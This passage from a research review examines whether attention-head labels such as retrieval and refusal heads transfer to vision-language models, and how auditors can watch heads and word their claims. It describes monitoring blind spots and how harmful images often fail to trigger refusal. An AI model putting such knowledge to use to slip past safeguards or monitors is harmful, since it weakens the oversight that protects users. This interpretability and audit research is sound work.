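The original finding may not hold even for the model it came from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Its researchers put a cue in the prompt and looked for the components that carried the cue's effect. For the model's answer, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and kind. For the model's explanation of its answer, the top 24 did 2.42 times as well as random ones, but that advantage did not replicate on an independent set of examples.

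The heads in the VLM may also have got their name from a different test. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Kadir and Sonntag found that the top 20 gaze heads and the top 20 visual retrieval heads, selected by attention from the question, had two heads in common. In seven other models, the top 100 of each kind shared from 25 to 86 heads. So an auditor can't assume that two names for "heads that look at the relevant part of the image" refer to the same heads, or to different ones, without checking the model.

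Heads that pass the same test can still play different roles. In five further VLMs, Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by their attention from the last token of the prompt and blocked those heads from attending to the image. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by at most 0.024 in four of the models, but by 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about role claims in general. A head may lack the role its name suggests even if it affects the output, it contains readable information, and researchers can reverse the effect of disabling it. The paper recommends matched interventions before anyone assigns a role.

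The assumption that no other heads do the same job is the easiest to overlook, because it matters only when the auditor reports that something did not happen.

### Watching 58 heads

For Qwen3-VL-8B, a list of the top 5% of heads contains 58. If a share o of the top text heads are also top image heads, an auditor who watches the K top text heads misses

$$\text{unwatched image heads} = K\,(1-o)$$

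With the overlaps that Li, Wang and colleagues reported for text and image retrieval, this gives:

| Evidence in the claim | Overlap with text heads | Top image heads unwatched, of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| printed words on the scanned invoice | 79% (average) | about 12 |
| the photograph | 51% (average) | about 28 |
| the photograph, worst case | 18% (lowest reported) | about 48 |

The overlaps come from six models and several input lengths, so the last column shows the size of the problem and doesn't describe Qwen3-VL-8B in particular.

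If some of the watched heads attend to the dent in the photograph, the auditor can report that they read from that part of the image, but not that the decision depended on it. If none of them attends to the dent, the auditor can report even less, because information about the dent may have reached the answer through the 28 unwatched heads.

Replacing the list with the top 58 image heads would help, but the new list would still be incomplete. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 4.4% to 10.2% of the heads accounted for half of the total positive retrieval score, depending on the model and task. A list of the top 5% therefore covers little more than half of that score at best.

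This auditor can test the model more directly by submitting the same claim with a different photograph and seeing whether the decision changes. That test covers every route from the image to the answer and doesn't require access to the heads. Watching heads is useful when the auditor needs more detail, such as which of six photographs the model took information from, or whether it attended to the dent or the number plate.

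### Overlap is not the share of function lost

The table's overlap of 30 out of 58 counts heads, which contribute unequally, so it doesn't show that the auditor misses half of the model's image retrieval. If each of the 30 shared heads contributed three times as much as each of the 28 unwatched ones, the unwatched heads would supply 28 of 118 units, or 24%. If each unwatched head contributed three times as much as each shared one, the unwatched heads would supply 84 of 114 units, or 74%.

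The differences between heads do seem to be large. When Li, Wang and colleagues disabled the top 1% of image retrieval heads, about 12 heads, the model answered 23.3% of questions about long documents correctly. With the top 5% disabled it answered 10.0%, and with the top 10% disabled, 3.3%. The intact model scored 48.2% on long documents from the same benchmark. If that baseline applies here, the first 12 heads removed about 25 points and the next 46 only 13. (The last step is hard to interpret, because 28% of the answers had become repetitive.)

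Adding up individual heads' contributions is also too simple, since heads can depend on one another. Image heads found with inputs of 8,000 tokens only partly match those found at 128,000. Yet when Li, Wang and colleagues disabled the 8,000-token set, retrieval accuracy on long inputs fell to zero for images and 9.1% for text, a larger loss than the partial overlap would suggest. Disabling the 128,000-token set reduced both to zero on short inputs. Part of this may be general damage, because disabling random heads from the same layers also hurts this model considerably. But the result is consistent with retrieval that requires several heads to work together, so that losing the shared heads stops the whole process.

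Some of the difference between two lists is also noise around the cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues compared lists of image heads from separate small samples, and 94% of the heads that made the top 5% in only one sample were in the top 7% in the other. An auditor could catch most of these borderline heads by watching the top 7% (81 heads) instead of the top 5% (58 heads). This would still miss heads that specialise in images and rank far down the text list.

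Only disabling the watched and unwatched heads separately would show how much function the auditor misses.

### What a borrowed name is good for

A researcher can use a head name borrowed from language models to decide what to look for in a VLM. Without the research on retrieval heads, nobody would have had much reason to expect that a few dozen heads in a VLM find the relevant picture among hundreds. The name also narrows the search, since testing 58 candidates one at a time takes about a twentieth of the effort of testing all 1,152 heads. But a search limited to the text list can't find heads that retrieve only from images. Testing a sample of other heads from the same layers would show whether the list misses much.

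Borrowing a head name is safest between models with the same backbone, where lists of visual retrieval heads overlap almost completely in the best case. Something similar seems to hold for safety, since *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same base model have overlapping sets of heads that matter for safe behaviour. An auditor who has tested a list of heads on one such model can reasonably start with it on the next, provided they run the tests again.

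A list of heads can be useful regardless of what the heads are called. Li, Wang and colleagues used their retrieval heads to search documents, ranking pages by the amount of attention from the question to each page. The right page came first 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best existing method they list. Averaging over every head gave 61.8%, so most of the improvement came from using the model's attention, and selecting heads added about three points. Anyone can check whether that gain holds on new documents without deciding what a retrieval head is.

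### Heads linked to refusal and harmfulness

The question matters more when a head's name refers to a safeguard. Several studies have linked particular heads in language models to refusing harmful requests, and an auditor might hope to use these heads to flag harmful images too.

Even for text, it isn't obvious what such an alarm would measure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studied a direction in the residual stream shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions the model can't answer for lack of knowledge. In all three models tested, heads whose OV circuits write along this direction affected it more than random heads did. Such a head could therefore be active simply because the model lacks a fact. These heads were mostly in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models but spread over early and middle layers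 in Gemma. According to the paper, its results don't by themselves establish a complete circuit.

Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and an auditor who watches only refusal heads would miss that case.

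Attention heads may not be the main place for an auditor to look. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes that in the model families it studied, refusal depends largely on the weights of the MLPs, especially those in the middle of the network.

The broadest evidence for image input comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten VLMs with 472 harmful intentions, expressed in words or in pictures. When the harmful request was in words, without an image, refusal rates ranged from 79% to nearly 100%. They ranged from 10% to 93% when the wording was neutral and only the picture showed something harmful, and from 62% to 100% when the picture contained the harmful content as written words. This last result resembles the finding that models mostly use text retrieval heads for rendered text.

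The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose intentions that models reliably refuse in text, and a photograph may leave more doubt than a sentence about what the user wants.

They then looked for individual neurons that contribute to refusal, where "neuron" means a single number inside an MLP or in a layer's attention output. They found 48 to 130 per model for text and at most nine for images. The text neurons also contributed when the harm was in the picture, but less, so images partly engage the text mechanism. These results don't show what the heads do, because each number in a layer's attention output combines contributions from all its heads.

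Two other studies suggest where the text mechanism fails on images. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that layers 9 to 20 of a VLM's language model clearly separated harmful from harmless text, but not harmful from harmless pictures. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) computed the difference in activations between harmful text that models refuse and risky text-image combinations that they don't. Adding this difference on image inputs made Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B more likely to refuse. So the later steps that produce a refusal seem to work for images too, but the earlier recognition of harm often doesn't trigger them.

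If that is right, a refusal head may keep its function in a VLM and still stay inactive when it should respond, so its inactivity would not be evidence that a picture is harmless. False alarms are also possible. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from text carry over to images and video, but unevenly across models and layers. Using them without correction made models refuse safe inputs, because the presence of an image shifts the activations. A threshold that an auditor sets on text could flag safe images for the same reason.

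Only a few studies have examined safety heads in vision-language models directly. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each head's output to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. When trained on 10% of the data, the classifiers for more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate, so information about harm is widespread. The researchers reserved the name "safety heads" for the few heads whose classifiers still did well when trained on 0.1% of the data. LLaVA-1.5-7B had fewer safety heads when prompts included images than when they were text alone, and its refusal rate was 24% lower. Further safety training increased the number of safety heads, and the refusal rate rose from 42% to 81%.

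The number of safety heads thus rises and falls with the refusal rate, but over only three conditions, and a count doesn't show whether the same heads are involved each time. The harmful prompts also came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from another source, so the classifiers may have learned some difference between the two collections other than harm, which would let a head score well without detecting harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by training on harmful prompts that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered.

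*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) took a method for finding safety heads in language models and applied it to VLMs. It found the most important heads in early layers, whereas the refusal heads in Llama and Qwen were in late layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods select for different things, but they show that "safety head" doesn't identify a single type. The VLM study also selected its heads using harmful examples that the model had refused, so its results show which heads matter when the safeguard works, but not what those heads do when it fails.

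No study seems to have selected refusal heads on text in a language model, found the same heads in a VLM built on it, and tested them on the same harmful content in words and in pictures. Until someone does this, an auditor can treat the text heads as candidates to test in the VLM, but can't rely on them to detect harmful images.

### Interpretability evidence in audits

It is unclear whether any system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), audit guidance or audit law from 2025 or 2026 relies on head types. There is pressure to rely on them, though. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) observes that regulatory audits, safety institutes and assurance standards increasingly call for claims that can be traced to evidence beyond a model's outputs or benchmark scores.

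That study tested how evidence from inside a model might fit into an audit report. It applied a fixed set of interpretability tools to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and compared four versions of the evidence over 60 cases. One version used only what an outsider can observe, one used internal evidence, and one combined the two. The fourth used internal evidence from the wrong case, presented in the same format. This is a good control because technical-looking evidence can persuade a reader even if it is irrelevant to the decision under review. The paper does not claim that internal access improves audits in general.

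The insurance auditor could use the same control. If reviewers find a map of "retrieval head attention" from another customer's claim just as convincing, the original map adds no evidence about this claim. A familiar head name can easily lead to false confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

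Other researchers have proposed ways to check the claims themselves. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests letter grades for claims about circuits, and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation provides evidence on each point of a list. The tool takes little effort to use and would catch missing controls, but it can't catch a control that researchers describe well and ran badly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with the strength of its method, using Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a system, intervening in it, and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

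### Wording that matches the evidence

The same idea works for head names. An auditor could replace "this model has retrieval heads" with one of four more specific statements:

| Wording | Minimum evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| same pattern | the same score on comparable inputs in both models, above chance in each, and repeated on new examples | a statement about where the head attends |
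| same role | the same intervention on matched tasks, with a larger loss than many layer-matched random sets cause, and another ability largely intact | a statement that both models need these heads for that task |
| same mechanism | tests in both models showing that the heads choose positions by the same rule, do the same thing with what they read, and get their information from similar earlier steps | predictions about inputs that nobody has tested |
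| inherited | one model's training started from the other's weights, and the head has kept its place | a reason to test this head first |

"Inherited" describes where a head comes from, so it can be true with or without any of the others. The first three are progressively stronger claims, but evidence for a stronger one doesn't automatically establish a weaker one, since two heads can have the same role and attend to different tokens.

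An auditor should also name the kind of input in each statement. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the published evidence supports saying that most of its top text retrieval heads are inherited from Qwen3-8B and show the same pattern on text. For photographs, the auditor could say that some of these heads also attend to image evidence, but that nobody has tested whether the model needs them to use that evidence. The insurer's customers could rely on this wording, though it is less impressive than "the model's retrieval heads were active".

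### Is this too costly for routine use?

The strongest practical objection is that nobody will run hundreds of controls for every head in every release, because auditors have deadlines and developers update their models often.

Measuring attention patterns takes few runs. Li, Wang and colleagues used 20 examples with the evidence at six depths, for 120 runs, and another 120 with an empty question. Lists of heads from separate samples of this size overlapped by 85% to 98% in the two models they checked.

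Testing a role costs more, mainly because of the random controls. Because beating all R random sets gives a p-value of 1/(R + 1), a simple correction for m claims at an overall error rate of 5% requires

$$R \ge \frac{m}{0.05} - 1$$

Testing one claim takes 19 random sets of heads, and testing twelve takes 239 for each claim. With 20 random sets, 400 questions and two images per question, as in Kadir and Sonntag's design, one claim requires 17,600 runs (21 × 800, plus 800 with no heads disabled). With 250 random sets, it requires 201,600. Each run only has to produce the probabilities of four letters, so the smaller test is manageable for a model with 8 billion parameters. For the largest models it could be expensive, and if the developer keeps the weights private, an outside auditor needs the developer's cooperation to run it.

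Kadir and Sonntag also recommend matching the random heads on how much they attend to images, trying head sets of several sizes, and running the questions with a blank picture. The blank-picture test takes little effort and should come first.

The objection is most convincing for mechanisms. Comparing what two heads read and write, and which earlier heads they depend on, is still a research project, and few audits will need it. An auditor who has time only for the attention test can still publish the result as "same pattern". Anyone who intends to rely on a head, for example by treating its inactivity as proof that a safeguard had nothing to respond to, needs the more demanding tests. They have to weigh the effort of testing against the harm of a missed alarm, and repeat the tests whenever further training changes the model.
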